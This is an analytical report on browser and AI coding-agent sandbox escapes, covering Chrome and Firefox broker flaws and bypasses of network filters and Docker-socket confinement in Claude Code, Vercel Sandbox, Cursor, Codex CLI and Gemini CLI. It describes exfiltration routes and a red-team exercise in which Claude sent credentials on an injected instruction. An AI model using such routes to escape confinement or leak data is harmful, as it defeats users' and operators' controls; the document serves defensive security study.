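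In *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?*, Drescher, Klein and Johns (2026) studied one family of these logic errors, those that bypass Site Isolation. They read 1,328 reports about Chrome and Firefox and found 39 flaws that let an attacker steal another site's data or run scripts as that site. The attacker had to take over a renderer before using most of these flaws.

Nearly all of these flaws were sorted into three groups by cause. In 28 cases the browser process lacked the necessary check, sometimes because developers had put it only in the renderer, where an attacker could switch it off. In 6 cases the browser process had the wrong site on record for a page, often after a complicated series of navigations. In the other 4, a renderer could get around a faulty check.

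Two of the flaws were in the same Chrome interface. In 2018, the browser process allowed a renderer to register a document under another site's address without confirming that the renderer belonged to that site. Chromium's developers added the check, but it did not run while a renderer was shutting down, because the browser process might already have deleted the record needed for the comparison. This gap led to a second report in 2020.

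Ordinary fuzzing would miss such errors because the browser process doesn't crash or misuse memory when it gives one site's cookies to another. Drescher and colleagues therefore built a fuzzer that tracks which site owns each piece of data. It opens pages from two test sites, an attacker and a victim, and plants a secret value in the victim's cookies and stored data. A modified renderer then imitates a compromised one by skipping its own checks and changing the site named in its messages. If the secret value reaches that renderer, the browser process has leaked it.

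In a month of testing, the fuzzer found four new flaws. The most serious, in Firefox, could give an attacker full control of another site's page, and Mozilla fixed it within three months of the report. A milder flaw let a compromised renderer read the addresses of all the links the user had visited, because Firefox deliberately sent that list to every renderer so that pages could display visited links differently.

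The experiment also supports terminating a renderer that sends an invalid message. Chrome did this in 8.7% of test runs and Firefox in 13.1%, which slowed the work so much that Drescher and colleagues tried disabling termination. The fuzzer then reported attacks that failed against the normal browser. Termination had been stopping attacks that would otherwise have continued after the browser process entered an inconsistent state.

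A Site Isolation bypass is an escape in the sense that sandboxed code gets data the sandbox should have kept from it, but the damage is usually limited to other websites. Drescher and colleagues say these flaws cannot expose files on the user's computer, though their own list contains an apparent exception, a 2021 flaw that let a compromised renderer read arbitrary files.

In early 2026, an AI search of Chrome's code found another case, a flaw more than 13 years old. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a compromised renderer could trick the browser process into reading local files. The browser process was a confused deputy with access to the user's own documents. A survey of memory corruption would not count bugs of this kind, however many exist.

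Logic errors of this kind strengthen the case that the boundary is dangerous, since nearly all of them are failures to check a renderer's requests. But they don't establish how large the boundary's share of bugs is, because Drescher and colleagues looked only for Site Isolation bypasses and nobody has sorted the other non-memory reports the same way.

### The escapes that attackers used in 2025

Most reported bugs never become working attacks, so it also matters which ones attackers choose. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, reviewed the 90 zero-days that Google's threat analysts tracked in 2025. Fewer than 10% were in browsers, the lowest level they have recorded. They think browsers have become harder to attack, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.

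They describe five flaws that attackers used to escape a browser's sandbox. Three were in graphics code, and attackers combined two of those with kernel flaws to get further into the device. One was in Android and let a compromised renderer send a harmful message to a highly privileged system service. Only the fifth, the handle flaw in Chrome on Windows, involved messages to Chrome's browser process.

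Charrier and colleagues stress that each of the five attacks depended on a particular operating system or type of hardware, unlike some earlier escapes that worked against the browser's sandbox in general. Yet all five went through a broker in the broad sense of anything that does for a renderer what it cannot do for itself, which includes Android's system service and the graphics process. Only one went through a broker in Chromium's narrower sense.

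## A handle flaw exploited in Chrome and found again in Firefox

CVE-2025-2783, the handle flaw that Charrier and colleagues list among the escapes of 2025, gave a sandboxed renderer control over Chrome's browser process on Windows without corrupting any memory. Two days after Google fixed it, Mozilla fixed a similar flaw in Firefox.

### Operation ForumTroll

In mid-March 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections that required victims only to click a link in an email and open the page in Chrome. According to Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll*, the emails were disguised as invitations to the Primakov Readings, a forum for scholars and other experts, and each recipient got a personal link that soon stopped working. The targets included media outlets, universities, government organizations and financial institutions in Russia.

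The attackers used one flaw to take over a renderer and another to escape its sandbox. Kaspersky captured only the code for the escape. To get the code for the takeover, it would have had to wait for another wave of attacks while users remained at risk, so it reported the escape flaw to Google. Fixing that flaw was enough to block the whole attack.

Google announced the fix in its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2025), dated March 25. The notice, as quoted in Truță's *Google Releases Urgent Chrome Update to Thwart Espionage Exploit* (2025), describes an update for Windows with one security fix. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2025), passed on Google's statement that the known attacks were limited and targeted.

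The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In the entry, which stack.watch's *Chrome Windows Sandbox Escape via Mojo Bug* (2025) reproduces, CISA attributes the escape to "a logic error" and warns that other browsers built on Chromium could be affected.

After escaping the sandbox, the attackers installed spyware that could record keystrokes, run commands and search for Office documents and PDFs. Kaspersky's reconstruction of the attack includes no kernel flaw, so the attackers apparently needed only control of the broker, which could already open the user's files.

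Kaspersky first attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group. Its longer account from October 2025, *Mem3nt0 mori*, traces the tools to Memento Labs, an Italian company formerly called Hacking Team, which used to sell spyware to governments. The link depends on similarities between the code in this attack and Dante, a Memento Labs product. Kaspersky found Dante in other attacks by the same group, but not in the ForumTroll infections.

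### How the browser process gave away too much

The browser process duplicates handles to its own resources for renderers. It also passes handles between processes that lack permission to exchange them directly, which sometimes requires copying a handle that a renderer has identified by number.

As Microsoft's *Exploring Handle Security in Windows* explains, a handle belongs to a particular process, so the same number can refer to a file in one process and to nothing in another. Windows also reserves a few numbers, called pseudo handles, that refer to whichever process is using them, or to part of it.

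A pseudo handle is a number whose meaning in Windows depends on which process uses it. Chrome's browser process treated a pseudo handle from a renderer as an ordinary handle, so Windows took the number to refer to the browser process. The renderer received a real handle to part of the browser process, with enough authority to take control of that process.

Chrome's message code already rejected one pseudo handle but did not check for the others. Kaspersky says pseudo handles made programming simpler and saved time on older computers, and calls them an "outdated optimization".

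The browser process was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Ordinary handles make this mistake less likely, because they work much like the capabilities Hardy recommended. A pseudo handle identifies something, but its permission depends on which process uses it, so when the browser process copied it, the permission came from the browser process.

That decision involved no memory error, so a tool such as AddressSanitizer would not have detected the flaw, and Zheng and colleagues would not have counted it in their survey. Kaspersky's analysts were puzzled at first because the code escaped the sandbox without doing "anything obviously malicious or forbidden".

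Rewriting the browser process in a memory-safe language would not by itself have prevented the escape. A Rust program can pass the same number to the same Windows function and get the same handle back, because Windows interprets the number. A programmer could define a data type that rejects pseudo handles, but that is also possible in C++, and Chromium now has one. A safer language might still have stopped the attack earlier if the attackers took over the renderer through a memory error, but Kaspersky never recovered that part of the attack.

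### The same pattern in Firefox

Kaspersky withheld the technical details until October, but on March 27, two days after Google's update, Mozilla (2025) announced that several Firefox developers had found "a similar pattern in our IPC code". Through this second flaw, CVE-2025-2857, a compromised child process, such as a renderer, could cause Firefox's parent process to return "an unintentionally powerful handle", which the child could then use to leave the sandbox.

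NVD's *CVE-2025-2857* (2025), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, preserves an earlier wording of the announcement. In that wording, attackers could "confuse the parent process into leaking handles", which closely matches the standard description of a confused deputy.

Mozilla rated the flaw critical and fixed it in Firefox 136.0.4 and in extended support releases 128.8.1 and 115.21.1. The flaw affected only Windows. Mozilla's notice mentions attacks that used the original Chrome flaw, but none that used the Firefox one. Tor Browser, a privacy-focused browser built from Firefox's extended support release, also needed the fix. Help Net Security's *Critical Firefox, Tor Browser sandbox escape flaw fixed (CVE-2025-2857)* reports that the Tor Project issued an emergency update for its Windows users.

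The Chrome and Firefox teams were not fully independent. A test for Firefox's message code, published by Mozilla, relies on files in a folder named "chrome", which suggests that some of that code came from Chromium. Firefox could have inherited the weakness with it, so finding the flaw in both browsers is weaker evidence of a shared cause such as Windows than it would be if the two teams had made the same mistake independently.

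Both browsers probably had the flaw partly because they shared a design, and not only because of inherited code. In each, a privileged process copies handles for less privileged ones, on an operating system where some handle numbers change meaning from one process to another. The browsers may never have shared the faulty lines, since the Chrome flaw was in ipcz, a library that Chromium's developers introduced to replace older message code. Kaspersky expects similar flaws in other applications and in Windows system services, which would fit a cause in the design, but it gives no further examples.

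Mozilla's quick discovery also shows how much a fix can reveal. Once Mozilla's developers knew roughly what had gone wrong in Chrome, they could look for the same mistake in their own broker. An attacker who studied the fix could also look for it in any product whose developers had not yet checked.

### What Chromium changed

On April 11, 2025, Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's platform security, added a rule to Chromium's documentation, according to its revision history (Gough, 2025). Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* tells programmers to avoid using raw handle numbers wherever possible. Instead, they should use ScopedHandle, a data type that does not accept pseudo handles and closes the real handle when the program has finished with it. For files and other common objects, they should use Chromium's existing tools for sending them through Mojo.

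Programmers who can't avoid using raw handle numbers must check them for every known pseudo handle, not only the one that Chrome's message code used to reject. They must not store pseudo handles for later use. Before accepting a handle that another process has copied into it, a process should also confirm that the number refers to a real object.

The guidelines describe how this kind of error can happen without a hostile message. When some Windows functions fail to open a file, they return the same number as the pseudo handle for the current process. If the browser process failed to open a file for a renderer and did not notice, it could copy that value and send the renderer a handle to the browser process itself. The Chromium project therefore tells programmers to represent a missing handle with an empty value that has no other meaning.

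A comment in Chromium's Mojo code cites an earlier bug in which an unchecked handle could give one process full control over another. Mojo now checks for pseudo handles when it copies a handle, even though ScopedHandle should already have rejected them. The second check gives some protection if a programmer changes or bypasses ScopedHandle's check.

Chromium's main check for pseudo handles is still partly guesswork because there seems to be no official list of them, according to a comment in its *windows_handle_util.h*. The check rejects a range of numbers based on values that have caused trouble in fuzzing. That makes it a denylist, whereas requiring proof that a number refers to a real object is closer to an allowlist. Mozilla has since copied the check into Firefox, so both browsers depend on the same guess about where the range ends.

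The rule appears in Chromium's *Security rules*, the same list as the Rule of 2. It covers a kind of error that the Rule of 2 does not.

On April 22, a researcher who uses the name Micky reported another way out of the sandbox through Mojo on Windows, CVE-2025-4609. Versions of Chrome with the March fix, which checked for pseudo handles, were still vulnerable. Google fixed the new flaw in mid-May and paid $250,000, the highest reward in its Chrome bug program, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. MITRE's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025), the official record, describes the cause in the same words used for the March flaw, an "incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances". Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* reports that the new flaw was also in ipcz and that an earlier Chrome bug had inspired Micky's search.

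In the summary of a later talk, *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Gough calls both flaws logic bugs and predicts that only such bugs will remain once developers have eliminated memory errors. He thinks a team improves security most after the immediate fix, by working out why the mistake was possible and hardening the rest of the product.

### Other exploited escapes in 2025 and 2026

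Google fixed eight Chrome flaws in 2025 that attackers were already using, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counted another eight by November 10, 2026. Many of the sixteen only let an attacker run code inside a renderer. The table lists exploited flaws that attackers used, or may have used, to escape the sandbox.

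| Flaw | Year | Where the error was | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2783 | 2025 | Browser process | Kaspersky caught attackers using it to escape |
| CVE-2025-6558 | 2025 | Graphics process | Exploited, and Google says it could allow an escape |
| Flaw in an Android system service | 2025 | Operating system | Charrier and colleagues list it as an escape |
| CVE-2026-5281 | 2026 | Graphics process | Exploited, but Google has not said how |

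CVE-2025-6558 came from poor checking of untrusted input in Chrome's graphics code, according to Google's description in Rapid7's *Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2025). An ordinary web page could trigger it. It is probably one of the three graphics flaws that Charrier and colleagues counted among the year's escapes. The other two may have been outside Chrome's own code, for example in a chip maker's driver.

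CVE-2026-5281 was a use-after-free error in Dawn, another part of Chrome's graphics code. Its place in the table is less certain because attackers often use flaws of this type to escape the sandbox but can also use them to run code inside it, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploited Zero-Day Among 21 Vulnerabilities Patched in Chrome*.

At least five of the other exploited flaws of 2026 were in code that normally runs in the renderer. One was in the code for page styles and one in the code for XML, a format for structured documents. The other three were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, including two reported within a week of each other in September (Constantin, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*, 2026; The News International, *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users*, 2026).

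No exploited flaw identified in 2026 is known to have been in the browser process, but this is weak evidence that attackers have stopped targeting it. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* says attackers likely combined one of the V8 flaws with a sandbox escape, which nobody has publicly identified. In the ForumTroll case, investigators recovered the escape but not the flaw exploited before it.

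Google's notices may also leave out some attacks. Its update to Chrome 158 in early December 2026 fixed 229 flaws, 21 of them critical. According to Schäfer's *Google Chrome 158*, Google did not say whether attackers were using any of them.

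## Network filters in Claude Code and Vercel Sandbox

Chrome's browser process answers many kinds of request, while the proxy that controls a coding agent's network access only has to limit connections to servers on an allowlist. Researchers still found two serious flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox within six months of its release, and neither involved memory corruption. This suggests that size and complexity are not the only reasons brokers fail.

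### What the operating system enforces

Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, covers the shell commands the agent runs and any processes those commands start. On Linux, each command runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the user's network. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

Most programs find the proxy through environment variables, settings that a program inherits when it starts. According to Anthropic, programs that ignore these variables, such as most database drivers, cannot connect even to an allowed server. The variables therefore exist for compatibility, like the interceptions in Chromium's renderers, and the operating system provides the security.

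The operating system only ensures that a sandboxed command's traffic goes through one of two proxies. One handles web traffic and the other handles SOCKS, a general protocol for relaying connections, and a command can use either. Both proxies have ordinary network access and check each hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. An organization that replaces one of them with its own must do its own filtering there, because Claude Code's lists no longer apply to that traffic.

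The allowlist starts empty, and administrators can make Claude Code refuse new domains instead of asking the user about them. Asking is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. The sandbox cut prompts by 84%, largely because commands inside it can run without individual approval, so users rely more on the sandbox boundary to contain those commands.

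The model cannot be relied on to make up for a broken network filter. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment, such as network and file restrictions, would work in this situation.

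Claude Code's network filter doesn't cover everything the program does. The built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. Local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, also need their own rules.

### An empty list that removed the restriction

Anthropic publishes the sandbox code as a separate open-source package called sandbox-runtime. In early versions, an empty list of allowed domains let sandboxed commands connect to any server, although the documentation said it meant no network access.

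The official advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-66479), reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), says that the runtime "did not properly enforce a network sandbox" if the policy listed no allowed domains.

The runtime checked whether the list contained any domains to decide both whether to start the proxy and whether to restrict the network. When the list was empty, it was reasonable not to start the proxy, because there was nothing for it to permit, but the runtime also left the network unrestricted. Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions. A user who writes an empty list has asked for no network access, unlike one who sets no network policy and may want open access.

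This error broke the principle of fail-safe defaults, and users had little chance of noticing it, because every command still worked.

The flaw is also hard to classify when counting escapes. The mistake was in the code that set up the sandbox, which turned a strict policy into a permissive one. The proxy was not running, so no hostile request deceived it. The flaw counts as a failure at the boundary between sandbox and broker only if that boundary includes the code that decides whether to run a broker.

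Claude Code's sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. GitHub user bendrucker raised the problem on November 18, and Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed it in sandbox-runtime 0.0.16 on November 24 and in Claude Code 2.0.55 on November 26.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. Guan thinks this understates the risk. OpenCVE's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the score, which include an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine, a limited loss of confidential data, and no harm to other systems.

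Those assumptions fit an agent's sandbox badly. Hostile code inside it needed no special privileges to use the network, and an attacker can use a stolen cloud credential to do serious harm to other systems. However, the flaw affected only users whose policy allowed no domains, and an attacker still had to get harmful code or instructions into the sandbox. A low score might be fair for the average installation, but the flaw exposed the users who had chosen the strictest setting.

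### Two interpretations of one hostname

The second flaw affected users whose allowlist contained a wildcard, an entry that covers every hostname with a particular ending. Code in the sandbox could supply a malformed hostname that the filter approved because it matched the wildcard. The connecting code then interpreted the name as a different server, which the user had not allowed, and connected to it.

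The proxy was a confused deputy, because it used its own network access to reach a server that was off limits to the sandboxed code. It checked one destination but contacted another. Chromium's broker has checks against the same kind of mistake with file names. A proxy can get similar protection by rejecting malformed hostnames, converting each valid one to a standard form, and using that form for both the check and the connection.

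By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials, so the network filter was often the main obstacle to stealing those credentials. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to treat the whole affected period as a "potential exfiltration event".

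The flaw had been present since the sandbox's release in October 2025. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its own security team had found it. The fix entered the public code of sandbox-runtime on March 27, 2026, and reached users in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan submitted his report on April 3, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate.

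Guan's account gives 2.1.90 as the first fixed version. Penligent, a security company, noticed the discrepancy and found that the release notes for 2.1.90 did not clearly identify a security fix. Guan told Lyons that he does not dispute Anthropic's timeline, so 2.1.88 is probably right.

### What users were told

Guan mainly objects to what happened after the fixes. Anthropic assigned the CVE identifier for the first flaw to the sandbox-runtime library and refused his request for one covering Claude Code, saying, "The root cause is in the library." Many Claude Code users have never heard of that library. The release notes for version 2.0.55 mentioned a change to how the proxy looked up addresses but did not describe it as a security fix.

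The hostname flaw received no CVE identifier, and it had no advisory when Lyons wrote in May 2026. Anthropic pointed out that the fix was in a public commit (a recorded change to the code) that "anyone can view". But few users read commits, and attackers can learn from them, just as Mozilla learned from Chrome's handle fix.

Anthropic doesn't always handle flaws this way. It published an advisory for Claude Code itself about another sandbox escape, in which a sandboxed command and the unsandboxed application could together write files that neither could write alone. According to the advisory, reproduced by GitLab, users with automatic updates had already received the fix. Automatic updates make an announcement less necessary, because they soon protect most users whether or not they read it. But users who don't know they were exposed before the update won't think to replace their credentials.

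Guan accepts that companies may reasonably differ over CVE identifiers but says "the advisory is a must". He also argues that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users without a sandbox at least know they are unprotected. This goes too far as a general rule, because the file restrictions still worked in both cases and the hostname flaw did not affect allowlists without wildcards. The argument is strongest for people who stopped approving commands one by one because they believed the network was closed.

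### When a rule is unclear

These flaws suggest that any network filter must interpret each request exactly as the component that carries it out does, and must refuse requests when its configuration is empty or unclear.

Anthropic's current documentation describes how Claude Code handles ambiguous IPv6 addresses in its network filters. IPv6 addresses contain colons, and a colon can also separate an address from a port number, so an entry without brackets may have two meanings. In an allowlist, Claude Code either reads the entry as including a port or drops it, so it never allows more than the user wrote. In a denylist, it blocks every possible meaning. But a denylist entry with no valid meaning blocks nothing, so a typo could leave a server reachable if another rule allows it.

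A valid hostname can also cause trouble, because it doesn't determine which address the connection will reach. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to, even one on the user's own machine. The proxy now looks up the name and normally refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. When traffic continues through a company's own proxy, that proxy looks up the name instead, so Claude Code's proxy can't make this check and again approves a destination that another program interprets.

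A product can also use named settings instead of giving an empty list a special meaning. Docker's *Policies*, which covers its agent sandboxes, describes a "Locked Down" setting that blocks all outgoing traffic until the user allows something, and a separate setting that removes the restrictions.

Some of Claude Code's defaults still favor convenience. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or administrator has configured it to exit instead. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it also allows connections to unlisted domains unless a stricter setting is on.

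A more basic weakness is that the program outside the sandbox can run commands without it. When a command fails inside, Claude may ask to run it again outside, where the network filter does not apply. Depending on the settings, the user, another model or an existing rule determines whether the command runs. Anthropic acknowledges that a command can end up running outside the sandbox because an injected prompt was persuasive or a tired user approved it. Administrators can turn this option off, but then commands that don't work in the sandbox can't be run.

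### An approved server as courier

Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox that runs code in small virtual machines. Its network filter works differently from Claude Code's. In a post about the design, cramforce explains why Vercel rejected three simpler methods:

- Controlling the lookup of domain names fails because a program can connect directly to a numerical address.
- Filtering by address is too coarse because one address can serve many domains.
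- A web proxy handles only web traffic and depends on programs being set up to use it.

Vercel's filter instead reads the server name that a program sends when it starts a TLS-encrypted connection. This works for websites, databases and other services, as long as they use TLS. Like Claude Code's proxy in its default mode, the filter decides based on a name that the sandboxed program supplies.

Vercel's documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, calls the filter "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration". On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published a way to get data past it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the flaw in general terms. Servers check the digital certificates that other computers use to identify themselves. AIR showed that a specially made certificate, sent to an approved server, could cause that server to contact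 an attacker's server and pass information to it. The sandbox never communicated with the attacker's server, so "everything looked fine" from its side, according to Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder and chief technology officer.

The connection went to the server that the filter had approved, so making the filter and the connecting code interpret the hostname the same way would not help. The server then used its own network access on behalf of the sandboxed code, which makes it a confused deputy, although neither Vercel nor its customer may have thought of it as part of the sandbox. Hoffman compared the risk to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also got out through a service they were allowed to use.

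The flaw can also be seen as an overbroad policy. Anthropic now thinks of each allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function available there. A customer who allows a server because it stores packages may not realize that the server can also contact other machines. Few customers could list everything an outside server does with the data it receives, so this idea is hard to apply.

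Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch. The proxy might fix it by ending each encrypted connection itself and opening a new one to the server, without passing on the certificate. But the proxy would then have to read hostile certificates, which has its own risks, as past memory errors in Firefox's certificate code show. This would also break services that need the sandboxed program to identify itself with a certificate.

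Vercel had recently invited outside researchers to test the product in a public challenge that closed on September 1. According to Vercel, the challenge offered up to $50,000 for a critical flaw, from a reward pool of $1 million. Hoffman says the certificate flaw appears to be longstanding, so it was probably present during the challenge.

According to Hoffman, Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix and did not yet know what the fix would be. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley. As of October 13, the flaw was unpatched. AIR had found no evidence that attackers had exploited it but could not rule that out.

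Customers can reduce their exposure in the meantime by making network access temporary, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* recommends. For example, they can allow a package registry during setup and narrow access before untrusted code runs. While a sandbox has no approved destinations, its data cannot leave through an outside server. Like Docker, Vercel can also keep API keys outside the sandbox, but that does not protect source code or other data that the agent has to read.

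## Docker and other host programs within reach of coding agents

Anthropic and Vercel built their network filters to serve a sandbox, but a developer's computer also runs many programs that weren't designed with sandboxes in mind. Some of these programs will act for a confined agent if it can send them a request or leave a file where they read instructions. In July 2026, the company Pillar Security began publishing a series of articles about escapes through such programs.

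### Seven findings in four products

Over several months, Pillar's researchers found ways out of the sandboxes in four products. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are agents from OpenAI and Google that developers run in a terminal, and Antigravity is Google's newer family of agent tools. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, sort the seven findings into four classes:

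- sandbox profiles that allow everything except a list of forbidden operations
- project configuration that is really executable code
- lists of "safe" commands that approve a command by its name and ignore its arguments
- privileged daemons that run outside the sandbox

| Product | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker's daemon | Each company responded differently |
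| Cursor | A Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | A Git extension acted on settings that the sandbox's path rules missed | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from automation settings that the agent had written | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A Git command skipped approval because its name looked harmless | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a reward |
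| Antigravity | The macOS profile left too many system features within reach | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |

In most of these cases the agent never broke the sandbox itself. It stayed within its permissions, and a program outside did the damage.

The Codex flaw in the table is the clearest example of a bad rule. Codex ran one Git command without asking because the command normally only displays information, but some of its options have side effects. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists Git options that write output or override settings among those that need approval in a stricter mode.

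Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines for this kind of activity, and its researchers do not report how many attempts failed. The series is good evidence that these routes existed in four widely used products, but not of what share of all escapes use them.

### Why a strict profile did not contain Docker

Docker Desktop runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel. On a Mac, the containers run inside a Linux virtual machine, and Docker shares the user's folders with it so that containers can work on project files. A daemon manages the containers and receives requests from other programs on the computer through a Unix socket, which is local and looks like a file.

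Cursor's macOS sandbox uses a profile that denies every operation its developers have not allowed. macOS applies that profile to the agent's commands and every process they start. Docker's daemon was already running, with its own privileges, before the agent did anything. When the agent contacts the daemon, macOS checks whether the agent may connect to the socket but does not apply the agent's profile to what the daemon does next.

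Chromium's browser process checks each renderer's requests against a policy for that renderer. Docker's daemon has no such policy for a coding agent, and treats the agent's requests like the developer's. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), without Cursor asking for further permission, an agent in it could use a privileged container to read and change files in the user's home directory, and could then run commands on the computer with the user's privileges.

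It is debatable whether this makes the daemon a confused deputy. Tymshare's compiler overwrote a file that nobody meant it to touch, whereas Docker's daemon worked as designed. The mistake was arguably in the sandbox's policy, which allowed the connection without accounting for everything the daemon could do. A socket of this kind works like a very broad capability, because any program that can connect to it can use all the daemon's powers.

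The escape depended on particular settings:

- **Cursor:** The user had to have Docker Desktop and leave the sandbox's automatic mode on, which was the default. The user also had to turn on network access for automatic commands. NVD lists one more condition, a separate command-line tool for development containers.
- **Codex CLI:** The user had to turn on network access, which is off by default, in the mode that lets the agent write to the project.
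- **Gemini CLI:** The user had to turn on the sandbox. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the default macOS profile then allows network access, so most users probably had nothing else to change.

### Three responses to the same report

Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* describes how each company replied. Cursor's developers agreed that agents should not be able to use Docker from inside the sandbox. They rated the flaw high severity and fixed it.

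Cursor 3.0, released on April 2, fixed the Docker flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). The release also fixed two other sandbox escapes, which Cato AI Labs had found and which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The official record of the Docker flaw, which scored 7.7, did not appear until August 11, so anyone who relied on vulnerability records to decide when to update had to wait four months.

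OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and that an agent could use it to write outside the project folder. It paid Pillar for the report but classified it as informational and declined to assign a CVE identifier, reasoning that the problem depends on the user's configuration. In Codex's current permissions model, a network proxy blocks access to any Unix socket that the user has not explicitly allowed.

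This argument has some force because a user who adds Docker's socket to an allowlist has chosen to give the agent Docker's powers, and OpenAI's *Permissions* advises using that option "sparingly". But the proxy is off by default, and OpenAI explains that turning on network access without it gives commands "unrestricted direct outbound access". Pillar's published configuration turns on network access and does not mention the proxy, so OpenAI's reply may not cover the case Pillar tested.

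Cursor's flaw also required the user to turn on network access, so dependence on settings can't fully explain the two companies' different ratings. They seem to disagree about what a user consents to. Someone who turns on network access probably expects the agent to download packages and read documentation, and may not realize that the same setting lets it control a privileged program on their machine.

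Google's team said the flaw was not a bug because its documentation already covered the risks. Documentation can be a reasonable answer when a tool has to be powerful and its users understand what they are enabling, but Google's sandboxing guide contains only a general warning that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks". Its instructions for running Gemini CLI inside a container include sharing the host's Docker socket with the container, with no warning there about what the socket allows.

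Anthropic's *Sandboxing* names Docker's socket and warns that allowing it would "effectively grant access to the host system". Users can make an informed choice from that warning, which is hard to do from Google's much less specific one.

Pillar Security describes a fix for the Docker problem only in Cursor, but some press reports gave the impression that all three products were safe. Techzine, for example, reported that the problem had been resolved. Fewer Gemini CLI users could now be affected. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, people on individual plans lost access to Gemini CLI on June 18, 2026, and are directed to Antigravity. Customers with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions can still use it.

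### What developers lose when Docker is out of reach

The obvious defence is to block local sockets unless the user allows a particular one. Cursor's macOS sandbox did this in early 2026 when network access was restricted, and it broke ordinary work. Many developers run databases and test environments in containers, so an agent that cannot use Docker may be unable to run a project's tests.

bdoyle0182, in *MacOS sandbox blocking Docker socket connection*, described the problem from the point of view of someone managing Cursor for a large organization. This user had followed Cursor's own example for giving the sandbox access to Docker's folder, but the connection still failed. In a related thread, *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker*, a member of Cursor's staff confirmed that the macOS sandbox blocked Unix sockets even when the user had listed their paths.

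Cursor's staff suggested allowing all network access, which also opened the sockets. Pillar's escape depended on this kind of setting. bdoyle0182 replied that an enterprise could not allow everything, and that without Docker the sandbox was "pretty limited" for its developers. The staff accepted the objection but had no date for a narrower fix. The threads concern version 2.6, so the workaround may behave differently after the fix in 3.0.

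These users needed to give the agent limited access to Docker. A socket rule cannot do this, because it controls only whether the agent may connect. Filtering requests would require a program between the agent and the Docker daemon that reads each request and rejects any for privileged containers or for access to folders outside the project. That program would be a new broker with its own attack surface.

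Anthropic and Cursor let Docker commands run outside the sandbox after some kind of review. Anthropic describes Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and suggests adding it to the list of commands that run outside it. In Cursor's *Run Modes*, a command that needs more access than the sandbox allows goes to a classifier, a small language model that decides whether it can run. This has been the recommended default since May 2026. Unlike the operating system, a reviewer can at least see what the command would make Docker do. But Cursor admits that the classifier can allow a command the user would have blocked.

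Docker solves the socket problem by giving each agent a separate daemon. *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (Docker, 2025) proposed wrapping agents in containers. Docker's current product puts each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and its own Docker Engine, the software that includes the daemon. The agent can start any container without anyone having to judge individual requests, because its daemon has no authority over the developer's computer. Docker also says there is "no path back to the host", which is too strong if the agent and the host still share a project folder.

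### Files as delayed messages

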